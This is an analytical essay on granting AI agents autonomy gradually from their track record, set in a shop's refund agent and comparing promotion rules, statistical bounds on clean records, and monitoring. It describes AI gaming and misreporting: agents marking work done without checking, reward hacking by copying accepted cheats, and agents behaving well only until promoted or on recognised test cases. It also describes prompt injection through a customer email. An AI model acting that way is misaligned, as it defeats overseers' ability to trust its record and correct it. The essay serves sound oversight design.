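To leave Pre-L0, the agent needs only a person's authorisation after an observation period. Every later promotion requires all of the following:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃).
- The correction rate is at or below a fixed limit: ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr.
- If the company has a validated program for scoring quality, a set share of the window's outputs reach the required score.
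- A person has explicitly authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

Demotion needs no authorisation. The system lowers the skill's level when the correction rate exceeds a second limit, or when the agent's inputs differ too much from those it has handled before. To rise again, the skill must meet all the conditions, including a new authorisation. Weber and Taneja leave the window size and both limits for the company to choose.

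Read literally, the requirement that the correction rate must fall means the rule never promotes a skill that has been perfect from the start, because its rate is already zero. A fall also isn't good evidence of improvement. With windows of 50 outputs and an unchanging true correction rate of 4%, the newer window will have a lower correction rate than the older one about 40% of the time by chance. The shop could reasonably drop this requirement for skills already well below the fixed limit.

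A low correction rate can mean that the agent is good or that nobody is reading its work. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend monitoring the reviewers' attention and occasionally planting known errors. The problem is worst at L2, where nobody reviews every output. Corrections become rare even when the agent works badly, so the correction rate stops being a useful trigger for demotion. The rule then depends mostly on its check for unfamiliar inputs and on automatic quality scores.

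### One score for the whole agent

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a post by Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a system that gives each agent a single score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions:

score = 0.25 · accuracy + 0.20 · safety + 0.20 · consistency + 0.20 · compliance + 0.15 · efficiency

Accuracy measures whether the agent completes tasks correctly, and safety whether it stays within its boundaries and permitted tools. Consistency is high when its use of tools changes little over time. Compliance covers its reasoning before it acts and its respect for guardrails, and efficiency falls when it retries needlessly. The score determines one of four tiers:

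| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0 to 40 | None | Read and list, with only two tools visible |
| T2, supervised | 41 to 70 | 46 | Write as well, though a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71 to 90 | 76 | Execute and modify, while the system flags anomalies for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91 to 100 | 96 | Everything, with audits only afterwards |

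Every new agent starts at T1, whatever its test results. To move up, it must keep its score above the next tier's entry level for a full window of 50 actions. It moves down when its score falls to the bottom of its current tier's range. The 5-point difference between a tier's entry level and the bottom of its range prevents flapping, in which an agent near a boundary keeps gaining and losing the same permissions. Without it, an agent whose score wavered between 69 and 73 would move back and forth between T2 and T3.

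Because the score is a weighted average, an agent with a safety score of zero and full marks for everything else would get 80 points, enough for T3. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety, though the post doesn't give its value. If the safety score drops below this minimum, or if a filter detects planted instructions, the agent loses its tier immediately and the system restores the last stable version of its software.

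Operators' rejections also cap the agent's safety score. If they reject 30% of its proposals, the score can't exceed 70. This cap works only if operators reject bad proposals. If they approved 97% of all proposals, as Claude Code's users do with permission prompts, the score could still reach 97.

The system also mixes a few invented cases into the agent's work. Each has a known correct sequence of tool calls and a list of forbidden calls, so a program can check the result without judging the agent's wording. This tests the agent without relying on a reviewer who may be tired, though a model that recognised the invented cases could behave well only in those.

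A subtler weakness is that an agent in T1 can only read, so none of the 50 actions that earn it permission to write involve writing. AWS reduces the danger by requiring approval for high-risk writes in T2. Weber and Taneja handle this step better, because an agent at L0 drafts actual refunds, which the engineer can judge before any money is paid.

### A trust score that starts high

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AGENTCAP, the system that issues a signed permit for each tool call, also gives each agent one score. Trust, t, lies between 0 and 1 and changes after every outcome:

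after a normal outcome: t becomes t + r(1 − t)

after an abnormal outcome: t becomes t(1 − d)

By default, t starts at 0.8, r is 0.01 and d is 0.3. Each permission can require its own minimum trust. In the paper's banking example, sending money requires 0.8, so a new agent has enough trust to do it from the start but can lose the permission. One abnormal outcome lowers a new agent's trust to 0.56, and it takes 79 normal ones to bring it back to 0.8.

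Three abnormal outcomes in a row leave a new agent at 0.274, below the 0.3 at which the system isolates it. According to the formula, the agent would need n normal outcomes to recover, where

1 − (1 − 0.274) · 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.8

which gives n = 129. But an isolated agent can't earn any of them. The system issues it no permits, so it can't make the calls that would produce normal outcomes, and every refused request lowers its trust further. Under the published rules, somebody would have to reset the score by hand. That may be the right result for an agent that an attacker has taken over, but the shop would need its own rule for when to do it.

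A long clean record offers little protection because trust can't rise above 1, and four abnormal outcomes in a row reduce it from 1 to 0.24. An agent with 10,000 clean calls can therefore survive only one more consecutive error than a new agent.

False alarms are costly too, because a refused request counts as an abnormal outcome even if the refusal was wrong. If a share p of outcomes is abnormal and we ignore isolation, then in the long run

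average trust = r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + dp]

A harmless agent that the system wrongly refuses in 1% of its calls would average about 0.77, too low to send money. To average 0.8, it could have an abnormal outcome in only about one call in 120. A company using such a rule therefore needs a very low false-positive rate, or a smaller penalty for refusals than for confirmed harm.

### The same history under each rule

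Suppose a new agent completes 200 actions in four batches of 50, and the engineer corrects 6 actions in the first batch, then 4, 3 and 1 in the next three. Instructions planted in a customer's email then lead the agent to request three refunds for orders that nobody complained about. The engineer refuses all three, and the agent makes no mistakes after that.

The designs leave some settings open. This example assumes that Weber and Taneja's rule uses windows of 50, allows promotion at 4% or less and demotes above 10%, with no quality-scoring program. It also assumes that the agent's score under AWS's rule stays in the high 80s, and that AGENTCAP treats only the three bad refunds as abnormal.

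| | Weber and Taneja (refunds only) | AWS (whole agent) | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (whole agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | L0: the engineer reviews every refund | T1: the agent can't issue refunds, so its first batch consists of look-ups | Trust 0.80: the agent may send money |
| After 200 actions | Correction rate down from 12% to 2%: L1, if the engineer authorises it | T3, without anybody's authorisation | Trust 0.97 |
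| After the three bad refunds | Correction rate 6%: no change | Score down by about 1.2 points: no change, unless a filter detects the planted text or safety falls below its minimum | Trust 0.33: the agent may read but not write |
| Way back | None needed | After a demotion, 50 good actions | 120 normal outcomes |

The three bad refunds are by far the most serious event in this history, but only AGENTCAP is certain to react to them. Weber and Taneja's rule counts them as three corrections out of 50, the same as three misspelled messages to customers. After one clean window, the refund skill would meet the numerical conditions for L2, if windows from before its promotion count. Only the engineer's refusal to authorise the promotion would then keep the agent from issuing refunds alone. In AWS's average, safety counts for a fifth of the score, and three errors in 50 barely change it.

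A stricter demotion limit of 5% would drop the refund skill a level, but it would also demote the agent for three spelling mistakes. The shop would do better to add a separate trigger for serious errors, as it did for forbidden actions in its evaluation gate.

AGENTCAP's reaction depends heavily on what the shop labels as abnormal. If the shop had labelled every correction abnormal, and the corrections had come at regular intervals, AGENTCAP would have isolated the agent after the fourth one, during its first batch. AGENTCAP would also isolate the agent if it tried another refund with its trust at 0.33, because the refusal would lower its trust to 0.23.

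### One level per agent or per skill

A single autonomy level counts success at one kind of work as evidence about another. In the history above, AGENTCAP's agent could regain the right to send money with 120 look-ups. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) proposes an intermediate design in which the system recalculates trust at every step and each tool or type of action has its own minimum. A company can then require more trust for refunds than for look-ups. But good look-ups can still help an agent qualify for refunds unless the minimum also requires evidence specific to refunds.

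Larsen and Moghaddam attach trust to skills. In their example, a sales agent assesses potential customers with full autonomy but may only write drafts in contract negotiations. Users' trust also seems to depend on the task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students who used the same general-purpose agent for five tasks, trust was lowest for drafting email, where the students also most wanted to approve the agent's actions. It was highest for recommendations, which they could ignore. The study measured how much the students trusted the agent, not how much trust it deserved, but it suggests that a single level of autonomy would be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others.

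Separate levels take longer to earn, because each skill needs its own record. If the shop handles 40 refunds a month, it would need five months to complete the four windows of 50 that Weber and Taneja's rule requires. A rarely used skill, such as restoring a backup, might never qualify.

Separate levels also make less sense for demotion than for promotion. If the agent follows instructions planted in a customer's email, it may do the same with instructions in a code comment, so the shop should restrict all its skills until someone finds the cause. But if the agent miscalculates a partial refund, the shop needs to demote only the refund skill.

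### Who promotes the agent and who keeps the record

AWS's design promotes the agent automatically, and trust also rises automatically in AGENTCAP. Weber and Taneja require a person to authorise a promotion. Larsen and Moghaddam do too, but they allow a fixed program to lower the agent's level after a serious decline. Their four levels are shadow (the agent only drafts), assist (a person approves each draft), autonomous-sampled (the agent acts and a person checks a sample) and full (the company audits the agent's actions afterwards).

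Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives reason to doubt that a person's approval adds much. But promotions are rare, so the engineer has time to read twenty refunds from the log before deciding, which isn't possible with hundreds of prompts a month. Much depends on what the company rewards. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest judging a pilot mainly by how quickly it reaches full autonomy, with decline and rollback rates as a check, which would give the team an incentive to promote its agent early.

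An agent must not be able to edit its own record. Larsen and Moghaddam store trust levels in the same collection of files that agents read and write, but block agents from changing those fields. Before an agent acts, the harness checks its level in a verified copy of the files, not the working copy. An attacker would then have to defeat the program that accepts changes or corrupt the information it compiles.

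Agents often mark work as complete without checking it, so an agent's own reports are a poor source for its record, even if it can't edit its autonomy level. Khan and Kumar K S propose five autonomy levels for each class of task, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent could run a group of agents that build on one another's work only if independent evidence supported at least 95% of its claims that it had completed a task. The company would also replay old tasks and demote the agent if, for example, it left more of its work unchecked after switching to a new model.

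The proposal is sensible, but Khan and Kumar K S chose the targets themselves and have not tested whether the targets lead to good decisions. Their prototype also records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so an agent could improve its record by running tests that fail. For refunds, the shop has better evidence in the payment provider's records of refunds paid and in customers' complaints about refunds that never arrive.

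### A ceiling that no record can raise

Even an accurate record can mislead if the agent can influence what goes into it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that test results, error rates and task histories often come from the same session that would be given more autonomy. An agent under an attacker's control could complete easy tasks until it had enough autonomy to do damage.

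Their answer is a ceiling that the user sets in advance. If B is the set of effects the user allows at most, and P is what the system proposes to allow at a given moment, then

current permissions = P ∩ B

Good results can increase P, but only a new decision by the user can change B. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent then can't cause any protected effect outside the ceiling. The proof assumes that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every such effect and that no tool does more than the monitor expects. The proof doesn't show that actions within the ceiling are good.

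The shop's refund caps of $50 and $500 are already such ceilings. An agent with a good record could issue a $30 refund without the engineer's approval, but its record should never raise the caps, just as no record exempts an agent from the resolver's 13 most severe classes.

### Records that no longer apply

Like an autonomy certificate, a record can stop applying when the agent gets a new model or tool. Zhang and Zhang add that a new subagent, or a memory that has become a standing instruction, can also make an old permission invalid. So can a change of task, even if the model and its tools stay the same. For example, moving from editing code to deploying it makes the next action more consequential. Zhang and Zhang would have the user specify in advance which changes leave a permission valid, and suspend it after any other change.

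Conditions outside the agent can also change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to the present situation. If a trading agent has performed well in calm markets and the market then crashes, its old results are still accurate, but they do little to predict what it will do now. The system could then lower the agent's trading limit or require approval for every order, and restore its freedom when suitable evidence is available again.

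A demotion must also apply to actions already under way. In one of Shajari's examples, an agent gets permission for an order, but the system lowers the agent's trading limit while the order is waiting in a queue. Each permission carries a version number, so the program that submits orders can detect that this one is out of date and reject the order. The shop would need the same check for refunds that are waiting when it demotes its agent.

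None of the three main designs fully deals with outdated records. AWS puts every changed version through release tests, but doesn't say whether a version that passes keeps the old one's tier. Weber and Taneja's check for unfamiliar inputs would catch some changes in the agent's work, but might miss a new model that handles familiar work differently. AGENTCAP's score would change only after the new version had produced its own results.

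Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation in which agents' performance began to decline after a median of 73 interactions. If real agents decline as fast, a record of 200 refunds could be out of date by the time the engineer authorises a promotion.

### Sudden and gradual decline

All three designs make it easier for an agent to lose autonomy than to gain it. This is reasonable because a mistaken promotion can cause damage, while a mistaken demotion mostly causes delay. How well quick demotion works depends on how the agent's performance declines.

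The best evidence comes from a simulation. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, generated 100 sequences of 100 steps, each with changing values for an imaginary agent's trust, stability and risk. They combined these into a readiness score:

g = 0.5 · trust + 0.3 · stability − 0.2 · risk

Each score corresponded to one of six levels. Under the quick-demotion rule, an agent lost its level at once if g fell by more than 0.10 in a single step, but it rose one level only after three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the top of its current range. A symmetric rule also required three consecutive scores for demotion, and a fixed rule never changed the level.

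The researchers made every sequence deteriorate between steps 40 and 60, either all at once or gradually. They then counted for how many of those 20 steps the agent had a higher level than its score justified:

| Speed of the decline | Quick demotion | Symmetric rule | Fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Over 5 steps | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Over 10 steps | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
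| Over 20 steps | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

Quick demotion was by far the best rule for a sudden decline. For a gradual decline, it was about as bad as never changing the level, because almost no single drop was large enough to trigger it. The symmetric rule was slower but worked in both cases, because it compared the score with a fixed boundary rather than the previous score.

Shihab and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that an agent loses its level after a sharp drop and also whenever its score is too low for that level, but they did not test this. AWS's design is close to this. It moves an agent down both when its score reaches the bottom of its range and after a detected injection.

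The rule also restored autonomy faster after the decline ended, in an average of 10.7 steps, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. But 56% of its promotions during recovery came while trust was still below 0.60, a threshold the researchers chose for the comparison. The figure for the symmetric rule was 48%. Because levels depend on history, two agents in the same condition could end up three levels apart, so a level can be a poor description of how an agent is doing now.

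The simulation had no real agent, and its levels did not control actual permissions. It defined "too much freedom" as more than the readiness score justified, so the results can't show whether following the score would prevent harm. But the weakness they show comes from the rule itself, so it would affect any agent whose work slowly gets worse.

### Estimating unseen risk

Marín and Chaudhary propose a rule that doesn't promote agents at all. Their system, RiskGate, estimates how much risk it may be missing and allows an action only if

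estimated capacity ≥ drift + bias + sequence risk + safety margin

Capacity is an estimate of how well the agent can handle the action, based on its past behaviour. Drift measures how far its recent behaviour has moved from its usual pattern. Bias measures whether it treats groups of people differently. Sequence risk comes from actions that look harmless one at a time. In one example, an agent makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, which together suggest that somebody is trying to stay below a reporting limit.

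RiskGate also tries to predict trouble. It combines several safety measures into an index from −1 to 1 and fits a straight line to the last 50 values. If the index is falling, the estimated time until it reaches zero is

t* = − current index / slope

If the index stands at 0.4 and falls by 0.01 per action, the system predicts trouble in 40 actions. This forecast could catch the gradual decline that Shihab and colleagues' quick-demotion rule missed. RiskGate also checks each measure separately, because one can fail while the average still looks healthy.

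The automatic part of RiskGate can tighten an agent's limits or stop the agent, but it can't loosen the limits. Marín and Chaudhary argue that an attacker could otherwise trick the system into relaxing them. This restriction also avoids the danger of an agent that behaves well until it is promoted. However, every false alarm can leave the limits tighter than before, so the agent gradually becomes less useful unless a person resets them. Marín and Chaudhary have worked through attack scenarios on paper but have not yet measured how the system performs.

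### What researchers have tested

Little of the evidence for the three main designs concerns promotion and demotion. Weber and Taneja ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, in which one model wrote answers and another scored them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had learned the professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, and a different way of producing answers brought it back to 0.957. This suggests the system can detect and correct a decline in quality, at least as another model judges it. The pilot had no confidence intervals, and it didn't test whether the promotion rule gives an agent more freedom at the right time.

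AWS reports no outcomes and offers its weights and tiers as a starting template. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a large drop in successful attacks, but they tested the whole system, including its permits and its checks on where information came from, so the results don't show how much the trust score contributed. In their separate test of 23 settings, the system isolated an agent after 1 to 10 abnormal outcomes, depending on the settings. Shajari tested a trading agent with a simulated broker and confirmed that its permissions shrank and recovered as intended, but didn't measure whether these changes prevented losses.

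Some evidence suggests that an agent's history helps to identify bad agents. *DynaTrust* (2026) describes a defence for groups of agents in which some behave well for a while and then turn malicious. The defence succeeded about 5% to 21% more often with trust histories than without them, and raised fewer false alarms. This supports using a record to restrict an agent, but it doesn't show that a good record makes it safe to remove a check.

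Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of real agents doing the same work under fixed limits and under a rule that adjusts their autonomy to their record. Such a comparison would have to count both the harm done and the approvals required under each, since a rule can easily reduce one while increasing the other. It should also include a simpler alternative, in which the shop's owners decide once, after a month's trial, that refunds under $20 no longer need approval. An adaptive rule is worth its extra complexity only if it does better than this one-time change.

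Until somebody runs that experiment, the shop could try a small version. The engineer would review a sample of past refunds and decide whether the agent may pay refunds under $20 without approval. If so, the engineer would still check a random one in ten of them to keep measuring the correction rate. After a single refund to the wrong person, the agent would again need approval for every refund. Any sign of planted instructions would also lead to restrictions on its other skills.

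## How much a clean record proves

Before the engineer lets the agent pay refunds under $20 without approval, somebody has to decide how many correct refunds are enough. Ten in a row is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an agent that gets one refund in ten wrong still has a 35% chance of producing that record.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an agent fails in a share e of its actions and the actions are independent. The chance that N actions are all clean is then (1 − e)ᴺ. If a failure rate would make the observed record very unlikely, we can exclude it. The highest rate that N clean actions leave open is the solution of

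(1 − e)ᴺ = d

where 1 − d is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, d is 0.05. The last column assumes that the shop handles 40 small refunds a month:

| Clean actions | Failure rates still open | Time the shop needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Up to 25.9% | 1 week |
| 59 | Up to 5% | 6 weeks |
| 299 | Up to 1% | 7.5 months |
| 2,995 | Up to 0.1% | 6 years |

Dividing 3 by the number of clean actions gives nearly the same answer, except for very short records.

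Taneja and Weber propose this formula for deciding when their permission gate can stop requiring approval. They suggest tolerating a 10% failure rate for documentation and tests, which takes 29 clean approvals, and 2% for merging code, which takes 149. The 25.9% is the highest failure rate that ten clean actions can't rule out, but they warn that it is often misread as the chance that the eleventh will go wrong. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, that chance would be one in twelve.

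A low failure rate per action can still produce several failures over many actions. At 1%, a year of 480 refunds would include about five wrong ones. With a limit of $20 each, those would cost the shop at most about $100, so 299 clean refunds are probably enough. For deleting a database, one failure is too many, and no record the shop could collect would be long enough.

The 95% level is a convention, and the harm a mistake would do is a better guide to how many trials are needed. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many clean trials justify release when releasing a bad system is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. If harm rates of 1% and 0.5% seemed equally likely beforehand, a tester needs 915 clean trials. For 0.1% and 0.05%, the tester needs 9,204. Kaur also defends clean results against critics who consider them worthless. A model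 that misbehaves 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of getting through the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used safety test, without a failure. For a model that misbehaves 0.1% of the time, the chance is 59%. A clean AdvBench result is therefore strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones.

The error rate also applies to each skill separately. If the shop tests 20 skills that all fail slightly more often than they should, about one will pass by luck.

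### Counts that reset after a failure

Taneja and Weber's gate sets the count back to zero whenever a person rejects an action. If p = 1 − e is the chance that an action is clean, the average number of reviewed actions before N clean ones in a row is

(1 − pᴺ) / ((1 − p) · pᴺ)

For a target of 299, this gives:

| True failure rate | Chance that the first 299 are all clean | Average number of reviewed actions to reach 299 in a row |
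|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 349 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 695 |
| 1% | 5% | 1,919 |
| 2% | 0.2% | About 21,000 |

An agent that fails 0.5% of the time is well within a 1% limit, but the shop would have to review the agent's refunds for about 17 months before it qualified.

A more serious fault of the rule is that every agent eventually qualifies. An agent that fails 1% of the time needs 1,919 reviewed actions on average to produce the record that was supposed to exclude it, and the shop then promotes it. The 95% confidence applies to one block of 299 actions chosen in advance, not to the best stretch in a long history. Taneja and Weber present such averages as the amount of review the reset requires. But they calculate them for an agent that fails exactly as often as the limit, so the averages also measure how long such an agent takes to be promoted. With a 5% limit, it takes an average of 392 reviewed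 actions.

A better rule is to set a larger block in advance and allow a few failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing software that controls simulated robots, gives the block sizes needed to exclude a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence: 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. For the shop's 1% limit at 95% confidence, a block of 473 refunds may contain one failure. An agent that fails once in 1,000 refunds has a 92% chance of passing this test, compared with 74% for the test that requires 299 refunds with no failures. The shop must not extend the block after a failure, because that would again give a bad agent extra chances to pass.

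### Failures that nobody noticed

The formula counts failures, while the shop's log contains only the failures that somebody noticed. If the reviewer notices a share c of them, an action looks clean with probability 1 − c · e, and the highest rate still open becomes

e = (1 − d^(1/N)) / c

| Share of failures noticed | Failure rates still open after 299 clean approvals | Clean approvals needed to exclude 1% |
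|---|---|---|
| 100% | Up to 1.0% | 299 |
| 89% | Up to 1.1% | 336 |
| 50% | Up to 2.0% | 598 |
| 13.6% | Up to 7.3% | 2,202 |
| 5% | Up to 20% | 5,990 |

The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. It is only an illustration here, because a wrong refund is a different kind of failure and the engineer may be better or worse at spotting it. But any weak reviewer greatly reduces what a clean record proves. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, 299 clean approvals rule out about as much as 40 from a perfect reviewer.

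Automatic tests miss failures too. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired security-sensitive code, and confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed its tests but had a security flaw. In one case, the agent had to fix a program that let outsiders run commands. It added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model. Current agents probably leave fewer such flaws, but tests can still miss them.

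Showing people more of an agent's work may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which people who checked a list of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

A second agent can check every action, but it may miss the same errors as the first. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested pairs of agents on 18,000 missions in which one handed its work to the other. When both used the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. Giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap, though choosing that model from another company made no clear further difference. The experiment measured how often both agents failed, not how often one missed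 the other's errors in a review. Sion and April found that a fresh copy of a model can catch most of the faults planted in a program. Still, the shop shouldn't treat agreement between two copies of a model as two independent checks.

At the largest scale, a clean record mostly means that no automated monitor flagged anything. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate from Anthropic's disclosures that its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week of internal agents' work, roughly one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts.

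Some failures are also not reported right away. A customer who received somebody else's refund has no reason to complain, and the customer still waiting for it may not write for weeks. The shop should therefore leave the most recent month out of its count.

### Correlated actions

The formula treats 299 refunds as 299 separate pieces of evidence. But suppose they came from 13 payment faults, each of which affected 23 customers. If the agent understood a fault correctly, it probably got all 23 refunds right. Kaur uses a standard correction for such clusters:

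effective number of actions = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With a correlation of 0.1, the 299 refunds are worth about 93 independent ones and leave failure rates up to 3.2% open. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 25 and leave 11% open. Kaur cautions that putting the corrected number into the zero-failure formula is only an approximation.

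An agent's results can be highly correlated when it repeats the same task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), agents answered the same questions up to 64 times. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, the correlation between repeats ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. At a correlation of 0.5, ten repeats of one task provide less evidence than single runs of two different tasks. The study used older models and counted wrong answers, which are much more common than dangerous actions, so the correlations for dangerous actions could be quite different.

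The remedy is to vary the tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that running 100 tasks four times each gives an error margin 68% smaller than running ten tasks 40 times each, although both take 400 runs. For the shop, 60 refunds from 60 different faults would probably be better evidence than 299 refunds from 13 faults.

### Tasks with several steps

Some dangerous projects, such as an agent setting up its own servers, require several steps in a row. To estimate the risk that an agent could complete one, evaluators sometimes start it at each step separately and check whether it gets past that step. A clean record then means that the agent never got past any of the steps.

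What such a record proves depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the agent gets past each of k steps with a small probability p, its chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly

B · pᵏ if every failure sends it back to the start

(B · p)ᵏ / k! if it keeps its progress

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies exact versions of this reasoning to a published test with four steps and ten clean runs at each. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If the steps are equally hard, the zero-failure formula with all 40 runs gives p = 8.8% for each step. The limit is then 169 attempts if a failure erases all progress, or 185 by a more precise computer-assisted proof, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

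An agent that can save files or notes between attempts is closer to the second case. Clearing its workspace after each failure could therefore make the same test record cover many more attempts. All these numbers depend on the assumption that an agent that an evaluator places at step three is at least as likely to get past it as one that got there alone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues did not test this assumption, and they cite research in which estimates from separate steps came out too low.

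### Changed models and tasks

Zhang and Zhang warn that an old permission may no longer be valid after a change to the model, its tools or its memory. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate agents, also recommends monitoring changes in workload.

A change in the workload can make a record nearly worthless even if the agent stays exactly the same. Suppose the record leaves a failure rate of up to e open for familiar refunds, and a share s of new refunds is of a kind the agent has never handled. In the worst case, it gets all of those wrong, so the rate still open is

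(1 − s) · e + s

If the shop starts accepting payment by instalments and refunds on those payments make up 10% of the total, the limit rises from 1% to 10.9%. Kaur argues more generally that a clean result proves nothing about real use unless something links the test cases to the real ones.

A kind of task may also appear in the record too rarely to show that the agent handles it reliably. If only six of the 299 refunds involved a foreign currency, the record can't rule out a failure rate as high as 39% for those refunds. The engineer could keep approving foreign-currency refunds and exempt only the others from approval.

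### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's conduct can also change because of what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

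When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their teammates' code, with each entry labelled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this. Both groups used the same model, so one sentence about the checking procedure was enough to make a clean record misleading.

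Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Early warnings from honest agents worked better. When a teammate pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the check had already accepted.

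The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes (39% against 32%). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

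These are strong effects in a narrow setting. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this resistance may depend on the situation.

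The experiments suggest that a missed failure can inflate the shop's record and also mislead the agent. If the agent can read the log of past refunds, it could treat a wrong refund marked "approved" as an example to follow. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The shop should also start a new record when the agent moves from working alone to working in a team, as it would for a new task.

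### Conduct after promotion

A clean record shows how the agent behaves while somebody reviews its work, and promotion ends that review. The agent's work may then get worse without any intent to misbehave. For example, an engineer who rejects a refund also explains what was wrong, and without those explanations the agent may repeat the mistake.

A system that deliberately behaves well only until it is certified is a harder problem. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that testing which ends at certification cannot rule out such a system. A longer record before certification doesn't help, so any remedy has to continue after promotion.

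The simplest remedy is to keep checking a random sample. If the shop checks a share s of refunds and notices a share c of the failures among them, the average number of refunds before it notices one is

1 / (s · c · e)

Suppose the agent starts getting 5% of refunds wrong. If the engineer checks one in ten and never misses an error, finding the first one takes 200 refunds on average, or five months. By then the shop has paid about ten wrong refunds, worth at most $200. If the engineer notices only 13.6% of the errors in the refunds they check, finding the first one takes about three years. The shop could check half of all refunds at first, which would cut the five months to one, and check fewer later. The harness should choose the sample at random after the agent has acted, so that the agent can't tell which refunds somebody will check.

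The shop can also measure c by planting fake requests to test the engineer's attention. If the engineer catches 18 of 20, the 95% Wilson interval for c runs from 70% to 97%. At the low end, 299 clean approvals are consistent with failure rates up to about 1.4%, instead of 1%. If the fake requests are easier to spot than real mistakes, the shop will overestimate c.

Finding a failure helps only if the operator can then withdraw the system's permission. Singh tested a monitor that watched a system continuously and could revoke its permission. The attacker in the test could see the monitor's rule and current score. Violations fell from 12 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks. One drawback was that the system carried out fewer tasks.

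### Scores that stay valid at every check

A team that checks its record every day and acts as soon as the numbers look good enough will exceed its planned 5% error rate, which is why the reset rule fails. Statisticians have developed methods that avoid this problem. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes them as valid at all stopping times, meaning the user may check continuously and stop for any reason.

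One such method, which Singh also analyses, keeps a running score much like the sequential test in *AgentAssay*. To show that its agent fails less than 1% of the time, the shop could start the score at 1 and compare that rate with a hoped-for rate of 0.1%:

- after a clean refund, multiply the score by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009
- after a failure, multiply it by 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1
- promote the agent if the score reaches 20

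If the agent's chance of failing is 1% or more at every action, its score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the shop waits. The reset rule would eventually promote that agent. An agent with a perfect record qualifies after 332 refunds instead of 299, and each failure adds about 255 clean refunds to the requirement. The method is stricter with middling agents, since one that fails 0.5% of the time has only about an even chance of ever qualifying.

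The guarantee also doesn't require the actions to be independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues built such a certificate for groups of agents, and in their tests its false-certification rate never exceeded 4.7%. The guarantee still depends on noticing failures, so the shop would also need its planted cases.

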